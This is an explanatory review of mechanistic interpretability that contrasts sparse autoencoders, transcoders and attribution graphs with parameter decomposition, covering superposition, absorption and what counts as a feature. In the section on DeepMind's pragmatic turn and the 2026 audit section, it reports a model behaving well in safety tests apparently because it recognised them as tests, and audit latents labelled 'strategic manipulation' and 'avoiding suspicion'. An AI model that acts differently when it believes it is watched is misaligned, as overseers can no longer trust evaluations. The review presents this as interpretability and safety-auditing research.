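# Parameter decomposition and sparse dictionaries: two ways of dividing a neural network into parts

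## How a neural network can be divided into parts

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Developers write a training procedure, which sets millions or billions of numbers called parameters, and no one can tell what these numbers do together just by looking at them. Researchers therefore try to divide a network into parts small enough to study one at a time. The established approach, sparse dictionary learning, divides the quantities a network computes while it processes an input. Parameter decomposition, a newer approach introduced in January 2025, divides the network's fixed parameters.

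### Weights, activations and one forward pass

A neural network's weights, also called parameters, are matrices of numbers that stay the same from one input to the next. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at some layer for a given input, so it changes with every word.

Our example is the small language model that *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) divides into parts. The model is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and has four layers and about 67 million weights. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. A single run from input to prediction is called a forward pass. In each pass, the network first looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token, and each layer then adds two updates to that vector.

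The first update comes from attention, which moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each layer of this model has six attention heads working in parallel. Within a head, a query matrix and a key matrix determine how much each earlier token counts, and a value matrix and an output matrix determine what information moves. The second update comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which treats each token's vector $h$ separately:

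$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $W_1$ turns 768 numbers into 3,072, the function $\sigma$ is applied to each one separately, and $W_2$ turns the result back into 768 numbers. The vectors $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constant offsets, called biases. Each of the 3,072 intermediate values belongs to one neuron. A common choice for $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Without a nonlinear step, the two matrices could be replaced by a single matrix.

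The running total of all these updates is the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts it into a score for each of the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this additive structure is convenient for analysis, because the residual stream at any layer equals the starting vector plus whatever the attention and MLP blocks have added so far.

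### Why the obvious parts are poor units

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) compares understanding a neural network to reverse engineering an engine or a piece of software. An investigator first breaks the object into simpler parts, then forms hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and then tests those hypotheses. If a test fails, either the hypothesis was wrong or the investigator divided the object in the wrong places. Sparse dictionaries and parameter decomposition differ mainly in where they divide the network.

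A network's architecture supplies some candidate parts, the largest of which are layers. Layers are too coarse, because a component as big as a whole MLP block plays many unrelated roles across different texts, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Tracing*. Attention heads are smaller but have a similar problem, and a single computation may also spread over several of them. In the four-layer model, one head in the second layer gives most of its attention, on average, to the immediately preceding token, but Bushnaq and colleagues found that other heads in the same layer also attend substantially to that token. Studying only the head that looks like a dedicated "previous token" head would therefore miss part of the behavior.

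Neurons are smaller still, and many are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. For example, if a neuron is highly active on both legal boilerplate and the names of birds, an investigator can't rely on either label to interpret its activity in a new sentence.

The case against neurons has become less clear-cut, however. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on sentences that require a verb to agree with its subject ("The secretaries near the cars have"). They ranked neurons by estimated effect, kept the top ones, and replaced the value of every other neuron with its average over a dataset. Removing or scaling down part of a network to see whether the output changes is called ablation. Substituting the average, as they did, is mean ablation, and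 substituting zero is zero ablation. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the right verb form almost perfectly, which is close to the number of latents needed from a sparse dictionary. Earlier comparisons had used the output of the MLP, after $W_2$ has mixed the neurons together. Measuring before that step reduced the number of units needed by a factor of about 100.

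That result concerns narrow behaviors. A small set of neurons can carry subject-verb agreement even if each neuron does other things on other texts. There is also some dispute about how unrelated those other things are. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) is motivated by Cammarata's proposal that much apparent polysemanticity is generalization across related patterns.

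### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. Suppose a network represents each feature (a property of the input, such as "this text is in French") as a direction in activation space, and represents more features than the space has dimensions. The directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so some must overlap.

Three features in a plane make the smallest useful example. Let their directions be 120 degrees apart:

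$$A = (1,\,0), \quad B = (-0.5,\,0.87), \quad C = (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

The dot product of the activation with a feature's direction gives a reading of how strongly that feature is present. If only A is present, with strength 1, the activation is (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A, −0.5 for B and −0.5 for C. The two false readings are called interference. A ReLU sets both to zero, so in this case the network recovers the strengths of all three features exactly. If A and B are both present with strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and each of them reads 0.5, half its real strength. If all three are present with strength 1, their directions cancel, so the activation is (0, 0) and the information is lost. The arrangement works only if the features are sparse, meaning that they are seldom present together.

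Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training produces such arrangements, at least in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five artificial features of differing importance into an activation of two numbers and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as a pentagon. For three equally important and equally sparse features in a plane, the best arrangement is the triangle above.

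Packing five directions into a plane as a pentagon leaves neighbors only 72 degrees apart. Their interference is positive, so a ReLU alone no longer removes it. In a worked example from *Math for AI safety* (2026), a feature whose value should be 1 is read as 1.31 because of its neighbor. High-dimensional spaces have much more room than a plane, because the number of available directions grows exponentially with the dimension if a small fixed overlap is allowed.

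Barez and colleagues stress that it is still a hypothesis that large language models work this way. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because features exactly at right angles to one another also produce polysemantic neurons if their directions are rotated away from the neuron axes.

### Dividing activations: sparse dictionaries

If features are directions that outnumber the dimensions, a method for finding them must be able to return more directions than dimensions. Sparse dictionaries can do this, unlike older techniques such as principal component analysis. A sparse dictionary is a learned set of directions that together reconstruct activations, with only a few in use at a time. Each learned unit is called a latent, and the property of the network it is meant to capture is a feature. The terms are separate because a latent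 is a product of the dictionary's training and may not match the feature.

The most common kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of the large one. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, an activation $x$ with $d$ numbers passes through an encoder to give $n$ latent values $z$, with $n$ usually much larger than $d$. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x}$:

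$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's direction. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the sum of the sizes of the latent values, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its strength. The sum stands in for the number of active latents, which gradient descent can't minimize directly because the gradient of a count is zero wherever it is defined. The penalty also shrinks the values of latents that should be active.

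A TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest latent values, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone, without the penalty. A variant, BatchTopK, fixes only the average number of active latents across a batch of inputs, so more latents can be active for a complicated input than for a simple one. Gao and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million latents on activations of OpenAI's GPT-4.

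An SAE describes an activation at one place in the network, but not how the next MLP transforms it. Tracing that transformation through the neurons is laborious because a typical SAE direction involves a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. In 2024 Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders as a way around this problem. A transcoder acts as a wider, sparser substitute for an MLP. It has an encoder and decoder like an SAE's, but it takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output.

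An ordinary, or per-layer, transcoder (PLT) covers one layer. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen and colleagues write the reconstruction for layer $\ell$ as

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the latent values at layer $\ell'$. Training minimizes the reconstruction error over all layers together, plus a sparsity penalty. The motive is economy. A feature that arises early and goes on mattering would turn up as a separate latent in each per-layer transcoder, as *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains, whereas a CLT can represent it once.

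### Dividing weights: rank-one matrices

Transcoders come close to describing computation, but they do it with new weights of their own. To divide the network's original weights, one needs a simple unit of which weight matrices are made, and the simplest is a matrix of rank one. Two vectors define it. With $u = (0, 2)$ and $v = (1, 0)$,

$$u v^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

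Multiplying this matrix by any vector $(a, b)$ gives $(0, 2a)$, so the matrix reads the first coordinate and writes twice its value to the second. In general, a rank-one matrix reads only the component of its input along one direction, $v$, and writes along one direction, $u$.

Larger matrices are sums of such pieces. Add a second one that reads the second coordinate and writes it to the first, and the total is

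$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

On the input (0, 5), the first piece contributes nothing, so deleting it does not change the output. On (3, 5), deleting it changes the output from (5, 6) to (5, 0). Parameter decomposition is based on the idea that a network may need only a few pieces of its weights on any one input, and that ablation can reveal which ones. Ablation can also be partial, for example multiplying a piece by 0.4 instead of removing it.

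Bushnaq and colleagues call each rank-one piece of a weight matrix a subcomponent. Subcomponents that belong together, possibly from several matrices, form a parameter component, which is a vector in the space of all the network's weights. The parameter components add up to the original weights. A matrix may have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, for the same reason that a dictionary has more latents than dimensions. But many different sets of rank-one pieces add up to the same matrix, so knowing the sum is not enough to identify the right set.

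### How researchers compare divisions

L0 is the average number of parts in use on an input, so a lower L0 means a sparser description. The counts are hard to compare across methods, because a CLT latent may write to every later layer while a subcomponent belongs to a single matrix. Low L0 with good reconstruction also does not guarantee insight. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent, by having a latent for each activation, and would reveal no structure. Feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones, moves a dictionary toward this extreme.

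To see how much a division has lost, researchers put the reconstruction in place of the original part during a forward pass and look at the predictions. Cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If $p$ falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the loss on that token rises from 0.69 to 1.39. The rise in cross-entropy shows how much worse the altered model predicts text. KL divergence compares the altered model's probabilities $q$ with the original's $p$ over all possible next tokens:

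$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence between the two models' predictions is zero only if they agree completely. The altered model can have a lower loss than the original even when their predictions differ. Suppose the original model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the altered one gives them 0.25 and 0.75. If the second token comes next, the altered model's loss is lower, but its KL divergence from the original is 0.14, which is an error for someone who wants to explain the original model.

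Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). Any two directions in the triangle above have a cosine similarity of −0.5. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses it to check how closely the direction a latent reads matches the direction a single neuron reads, and in its subtitle calls many transcoder features "neurons in disguise".

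Researchers often use the intruder test to measure whether a person can make sense of a part. A judge sees five short passages, four of which activate the part, and must pick out the one that doesn't. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, took the test themselves on 56 SAE latents from a small language model and averaged 65%, rising to 78% on the passages that activated the latents most strongly. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked the latents in much the same order (a correlation of 0.85), so later work can use a language model as the judge. A high score means that the inputs that activate a part have something recognizable in common. The test does not measure how the part affects the network's output.

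Should researchers divide a network's activations or its weights? Are the two approaches rival research programs, in the philosopher Imre Lakatos's sense, or can they be parts of the same program?

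## The case for sparse dictionaries of activations

The argument for dividing activations starts from the two assumptions behind superposition: a network represents each feature as a direction, and only a few features are present on each input.

The first assumption is weaker than it may look, because it concerns only the format in which a network stores an answer. Working out whether a text is sarcastic may still take many nonlinear steps. Elhage and colleagues argue that directions are the natural format, because matrix multiplications make up most of a network's arithmetic and a neuron in the next layer can read a direction with one dot product. Networks could use other formats, but reading them back would take extra layers. The second assumption comes from the data. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that a large collection of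 texts may span a great many concepts while a single sentence contains very few.

If both assumptions hold, activations are a natural place to look for features. Each weight matrix has to handle all the features, whereas an activation comes from one input and should contain only a few. A method that favors describing each activation with few features therefore has a chance of finding the right ones. Elhage and colleagues suggest thinking of a network as a noisy simulation of a much larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. A sparse dictionary is an attempt to recover those neurons.

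Some parts of a network, such as the word embeddings (the vectors a model looks up for its tokens), have no neurons to study. Multiplying all the embeddings by an invertible matrix $M$, and the weights applied to them by $M^{-1}$, changes the individual coordinates but leaves the model's outputs the same. So there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean something, and researchers have to search for meaningful directions.

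The weak point of the argument is the definition of "feature". Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and used the one in which a feature is a property that would have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. This is hard to apply to a real model because it refers to a network nobody has. In practice, researchers judge a dictionary by whether its latents make sense to people and whether changing them has sensible effects.

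### From single latents to attribution graphs

The early results were impressive by those standards. In 2023 two teams trained sparse autoencoders on small language models and found latents with short descriptions such as "Arabic text". In 2024 Anthropic trained dictionaries with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model. Some of these latents responded to the same concept in different languages and in images, according to Feedbagel's *Anthropic researchers extract interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet using sparse autoencoders* (2026). Latents also affected the model's output. When Anthropic increased the activation of one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the chatbot mentioned the bridge in its answers whatever the question.

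However, a list of latents doesn't explain how one latent leads to another. Anthropic addressed this in 2025 with the attribution graph, a diagram of which latents influenced which others as the network produced a particular output. Ameisen and colleagues build the graph from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) in four steps.

First they substitute the CLT for all the MLPs in the model. The result is too inaccurate to study directly. In an 18-layer test model, with 10 million latents, it agreed with the original on the most likely next token in 50% of cases. (They had left out the easiest tokens, which the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, and those it got wrong.)

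Second, they correct the substitute for the prompt at hand. At every layer and token, they add an error term equal to whatever the CLT failed to reconstruct. They also freeze the attention patterns and the factors by which the model rescales its vectors at their values from the original forward pass. The corrected version gives exactly the original outputs on this one prompt.

Third, they compute the connections. With attention and rescaling fixed, the direct influence of a source latent $s$ on a target latent $t$ is linear:

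$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined weight of all the direct routes from the source to the target. If the source has activation 3 and the weight is 0.5, the source contributes 1.5 to the target. A latent's input is the sum of the contributions it receives, including those from error terms, and the latent becomes active if that input passes a threshold.

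Finally, because a short prompt can produce millions of connections, researchers use a pruning algorithm to keep those with the most influence on the output. The default setting removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behavior explained by about 20%. Researchers then group latents with similar roles by hand. For example, three latents for "digital" in different contexts may have the same role in a given prompt.

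### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a CLT with 30 million latents. The model completes one of the paper's prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It might work out the state and then its capital, or it might have memorized the association.

In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, and the word "capital" activates a group of latents that promote naming a capital city. The Texas latents and the capital-naming latents both activate a third group, which raises the score of the token "Austin". The researchers also found a shortcut alongside this two-step route, so the model seems to rely partly on memorized association too.

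They then tested the graph on the original model by setting each group to a negative multiple of its normal value. When they inhibited the Dallas group, the Texas group weakened, the capital-naming group stayed largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the capital-naming group, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. In the most telling test, they took the California latents from a matching prompt about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt, and suppressed the Texas latents, and the model answered "Sacramento".

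Some of these tests provide stronger evidence than others. The intervention holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects within those layers are guaranteed to match the graph. The weakening of the Texas latents may therefore be partly automatic. Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. The swap changes the output to "Sacramento", which we wouldn't expect if the model had only memorized a link from Dallas to Austin.

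Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model is doing. The largest CLT for Haiku had a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 latents active per token. Still, the connections in the graphs are better than guesses. When Ameisen and colleagues removed one latent and measured the effect on another, the size of the effect had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph.

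### Finding what nobody thought to look for

In another of these case studies, the researchers asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet, gave it a first line ending in "grab it", and got a second line ending in "rabbit". They expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the last word. Instead, latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line had begun. When the researchers suppressed these and turned up a latent for "green", the final word changed only if they intervened at the line break. Defenders of the approach most value results like this one, where the method revealed planning although it wasn't designed to look for it.

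Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, makes the same distinction. His team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and for the first half of the year mainly tried to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says he learned little from this work, and that this changed when the team began to ask what the technique could do. It turned out to be "pretty great" at suggesting explanations the researchers hadn't expected. When they already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler tools worked better. These were linear probes (classifiers trained on labeled activations) and steering vectors (directions found by subtracting the activations on one kind of prompt from those on another).

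An example from Anthropic influenced the DeepMind team's thinking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behavior in a set of safety tests, apparently because it could tell that they were tests. Subtracting a steering vector for "this is a test" raised the measured rate of misaligned behavior to about 8%. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders did no better at this than the steering vector, despite years of work on them. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. It still considered them useful, but not useful enough to justify how much of the field's effort went into them.

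From this pattern, Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are less useful for finding or acting on a concept the researcher has already specified than for discovering concepts the researcher hasn't specified. A dictionary can be expected to do worse at detection because its reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. In one successful case of discovery, researchers wanted to know what makes people click on news headlines. They trained a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the latents that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model directly or using older methods of text analysis, and human raters found them more helpful.

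Peng and colleagues add that an unreliable tool can still be useful for discovery, because once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept themselves and check whether the pattern holds. These checks can catch false leads, but they don't reveal concepts the dictionary missed. In the poetry study, latents for planned words appeared in only about half of the poems. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the CLT may have had no latents for the words the model planned. The researchers could not tell which.

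Some defenders want sparse dictionaries to be more than a tool for generating hypotheses. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga calls the turn against sparse autoencoders an overcorrection, while admitting that they had not helped in the author's own research. According to the essay, sparse autoencoders explain only about 80% of the variance in activations, but researchers can represent the rest with an error term. If that term matters a great deal in a circuit, they know that the dictionary has missed something. The essay treats the remaining problems as reasons to improve the method, perhaps by letting earlier tokens influence which latents are active, or by replacing the assumption that features are directions.

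### Use in 2026

Researchers outside the large companies can now use these methods. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that produces attribution graphs for models with downloadable weights.

Anthropic now uses sparse dictionaries, among other tools, to examine models before release. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the company reported that it had tried both attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder latents as practical tools in its alignment assessment. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April, it trained a sparse autoencoder about two-thirds of the way through the network and used gradients to estimate which latents had influenced a given action. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that work, lists latents with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". This is close to the use Nanda recommends, since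 an auditor often doesn't know in advance what a model is doing wrong.

Dictionaries now have competition even in explaining activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in ordinary text and another to rebuild the activation from the description. This method doesn't require features to be directions or few of them to be present. In the audit of Opus 4.6, it revealed cases where the model represented that it was being tested without saying so. Anthropic has also developed the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes an improved version that needs only one linear map per layer.

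For years the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team was to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has shifted from this goal toward work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 18 months. DeepMind's team had made a similar shift a year earlier. A leading laboratory still uses sparse dictionaries, mostly to investigate particular behaviors.

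### What a meaningful latent shows

A latent may be active on recognizably similar texts even if the network doesn't use what those texts have in common. This hardly matters in the headline study, because the researchers wanted to learn about headlines and used the network only to represent them. The study's success is therefore good evidence that sparse autoencoders are useful, but almost no evidence about how a language model computes.

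Interventions provide stronger evidence. The answer "Sacramento" shows that the model's later layers respond to the California direction roughly as they would if the prompt had been about California. It is much harder to establish that the graph correctly describes the intermediate steps. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a CLT with no reconstruction error on its training data could compute its outputs differently from the original model.

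In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a graph built from per-layer transcoders for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contains a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) collapses this chain into latents in the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read. But the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which the CLT graph omits. If this reinforcement also happens in the original model, the CLT graph is wrong about the mechanism. An error term doesn't reveal this mistake, because it measures only what the CLT failed to reconstruct. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes to the original model and to the corrected substitute. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, and the differences grew considerably over the following layers.

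A more basic gap is that attribution graphs don't explain attention. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", a model will predict "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally". But the method takes the attention pattern as given, so the graph leaves out the important step, which is that the model attended to that "Sally" because it also came after "Aunt".

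An attribution graph also covers only one prompt. A CLT has fixed weights between its latents, which in principle apply to all prompts. But many of the largest weights connect latents that are never active together, so they have no effect on real text. For a latent that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections had no clear relation to games. Weighting the connections by how often the latents are active together gave a more sensible list, but that list depends heavily on the statistics of the text as well as on the weights.

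Cammarata has recently challenged the premise that researchers need a dictionary at all. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) have one main job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise find that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can capture what they do. In 2025, however, Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder clearly beat neurons on their measures of interpretability, even after they discarded weak neuron activations. They also noted that the rest of their method works with neurons in place of latents. If Cammarata is right, researchers could draw attribution graphs from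 the model's own MLP neurons and would not have to ask whether a transcoder computes in the same way.

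## The objections to sparse dictionaries, and the replies

Some of the researchers who now divide weights used to work on sparse autoencoders. Apollo Research, which developed the first parameter decomposition method, said in January 2025 that it turned to dividing weights because existing methods struggled with feature splitting, multidimensional features, and representations spread over several layers. Dictionary researchers have since reduced some of these problems by changing how they train dictionaries. Other objections apply to any method that divides activations, however well researchers train it.

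### Splitting and absorption

A sparsity penalty can distort a dictionary even if a network's features are directions and are sparse. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) showed that this happens when one feature implies another. For example, if a word is "short", it starts with S. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" and "is the word short" by perpendicular unit vectors $s$ and $t$. On the word "short", the activation is $s + t$.

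A dictionary with one latent for $s$ and one for $t$ needs both latents to be active on "short", each with value 1, so the penalty on the sum of the values is 2. If the second latent's direction is instead $(s+t)/\sqrt{2}$, it can reconstruct the activation alone, with value 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty falls from 2 to 1.41. Training therefore favors a dictionary whose "starts with S" latent is active on other words that start with S but not on "short". Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one.

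They first produced the effect with artificial data, training a sparse autoencoder with four latents on combinations of four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When the second feature could occur only together with the first, the latent for the first stopped responding whenever the second was present. The latents for the other two features were unaffected.

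They then looked for absorption in Google's open model Gemma 2 2B, using sparse autoencoders published by Google DeepMind. First letters make a convenient test because the right answer is known for every word. In the third layer, latent 6510 appeared to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (a score of 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms). But it was inactive on "short", which a linear probe on the same activations classified correctly.

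Another latent, 1085, was active instead, and it responded to variants of the word such as "short" and "SHORT". Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But latent 1085 was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Ablating it affected the model's preference for S much more than ablating any other latent did. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from latent 1085, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. So on this word, the latent for "short" carried the first-letter information.

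Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that others had published. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates. Absorption could be a serious problem for safety work, because a latent that seems to detect deception might miss some kinds of it. An investigator who looks only at the texts that activate the latent would never see the cases it misses, and the latent could also do well on the intruder test.

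Ordinary feature splitting does less harm. For instance, one of the dictionaries had separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L, and an investigator could easily find both and use them together.

The best-known repair is the Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one dictionary so that its first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activation on their own, then its first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Apart from a term that discourages permanently inactive latents, the training loss is

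$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. The smallest dictionary doesn't have room for a latent for every word, so its "starts with S" latent has to cover "short" as well. A latent for "short" that appears only in a larger dictionary can add detail, but if it takes over the general latent's job, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction gets worse.

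On Gemma 2 2B, with 40 latents active on average, the Matryoshka autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK autoencoder. It needed one latent per first letter instead of three. However, it explained 70% of the variance, down from 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that these faults come from shortsighted training objectives rather than from fundamental limits of sparse autoencoders.

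Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, built the hierarchy into the dictionary itself. Each latent can have a parent, and a latent with a parent can be active only when the parent is. On GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the tree design roughly matched the Matryoshka design on splitting and absorption and gave better reconstructions, but many of its latents were never active. Another hierarchical design, the matching pursuit autoencoder, reconstructed activations best of all but did worse than an ordinary TopK autoencoder on both splitting and absorption.

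Cao and colleagues also found that apparent hierarchies can be spurious. Researchers had usually treated one latent as the parent of another if it was active whenever the other was. By this test, a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" was a child of a latent for words like "today" and "morning", because the second latent was also weakly active on the political words. Cao and colleagues add the requirement that both latents point in roughly the direction that a probe finds for the child's concept.

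Absorption is therefore mainly a problem with particular training recipes, and researchers have largely repaired it on the tests they use. Those tests rely heavily on first letters, where researchers already know which general feature to look for. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nested training, one of the repairs, doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents will appear in another training run or at another level of sparsity.

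### What counts as a feature

We can say that a latent has missed a feature only if we know what the feature is. This is easy for first letters, but no accepted definition covers the general case. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), which introduced parameter decomposition, rejects all three definitions that Elhage and colleagues considered. If any function of the input can be a feature, then "cat or car" is as good a feature as "cat". If features must be properties that people can interpret, then a network can't have features for concepts people don't yet understand. The definition that Elhage and colleagues adopted is somewhat circular, because it defines a feature in one network in terms of a neuron in another.

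Braun and colleagues suggest defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism, meaning a step of the network's algorithm. By this definition, a network has a "cat or car" feature only if it has a mechanism devoted to that combination.

This helps only as far as we can say what a mechanism is. Braun and colleagues identify mechanisms with the parameter components that give the shortest description of what the network does, so their definition also depends on a method. It has the advantage of referring to the network's own weights, but Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist in networks more complicated than toy models. The lack of a definition is a difficulty for both approaches.

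Defenders of dictionaries can answer that research doesn't have to wait for a definition. Sharkey and colleagues, whose review includes contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research, agree that satisfactory formal definitions are missing, but say that even confused concepts can be useful in practice. Without a definition, though, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against the approach. A comment on *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* makes this complaint, saying that researchers often left the hypothesis about features vague and that vague hypotheses are difficult to disprove. The essay examines a stronger version that is at least open to counterexamples. It holds that a feature is a direction with a specific function in the model, and that any mechanism can be usefully broken down into such directions.

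### Features with a shape

Some possible counterexamples come from how features are arranged. In some models, the directions for the days of the week form a circle. A dictionary can have one latent for each day, but a list of seven latents doesn't show that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. If the network used the circle to work out which day comes two days after Monday, the list would leave out the structure that made the calculation possible. Sharkey and colleagues describe this as treating features like a "bag" with no internal structure.

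A dictionary can also cover a continuous curve by assigning a latent to each short segment. In GPT-2 small, for example, a set of latents divides up the curve that represents a token's position in the text. The dictionary may reconstruct the curve well, but nothing in it indicates that these latents belong together.

Lee Sharkey, who did early work on sparse autoencoders and later helped to develop parameter decomposition, discussed the problem with Filan in episode 41 of the podcast AXRP. He said that the latents for Einstein, Munich and lederhosen point in somewhat similar directions. If latents were the basic units of a network's computation, we wouldn't expect them to share a hidden variable like this. He hypothesized that the directions are similar because later parts of the network apply the same "German" computation to all of them. Researchers would need to study those computations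 to explain the arrangement. He conceded that this might only "kick the can down the road", since the units of computation could have a geometry of their own.

How much this matters depends on how a network uses the arrangement of its features. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that a bag of features may be adequate if only local relationships count, but not if an explanation requires each feature's position relative to all the others. Better dictionaries can also recover some of the geometry. Cao and colleagues plotted the directions of latents with the same parent alongside the activations. In two of their three examples, the directions pointed toward the matching clusters of activations, but in the third, one latent pointed the opposite way.

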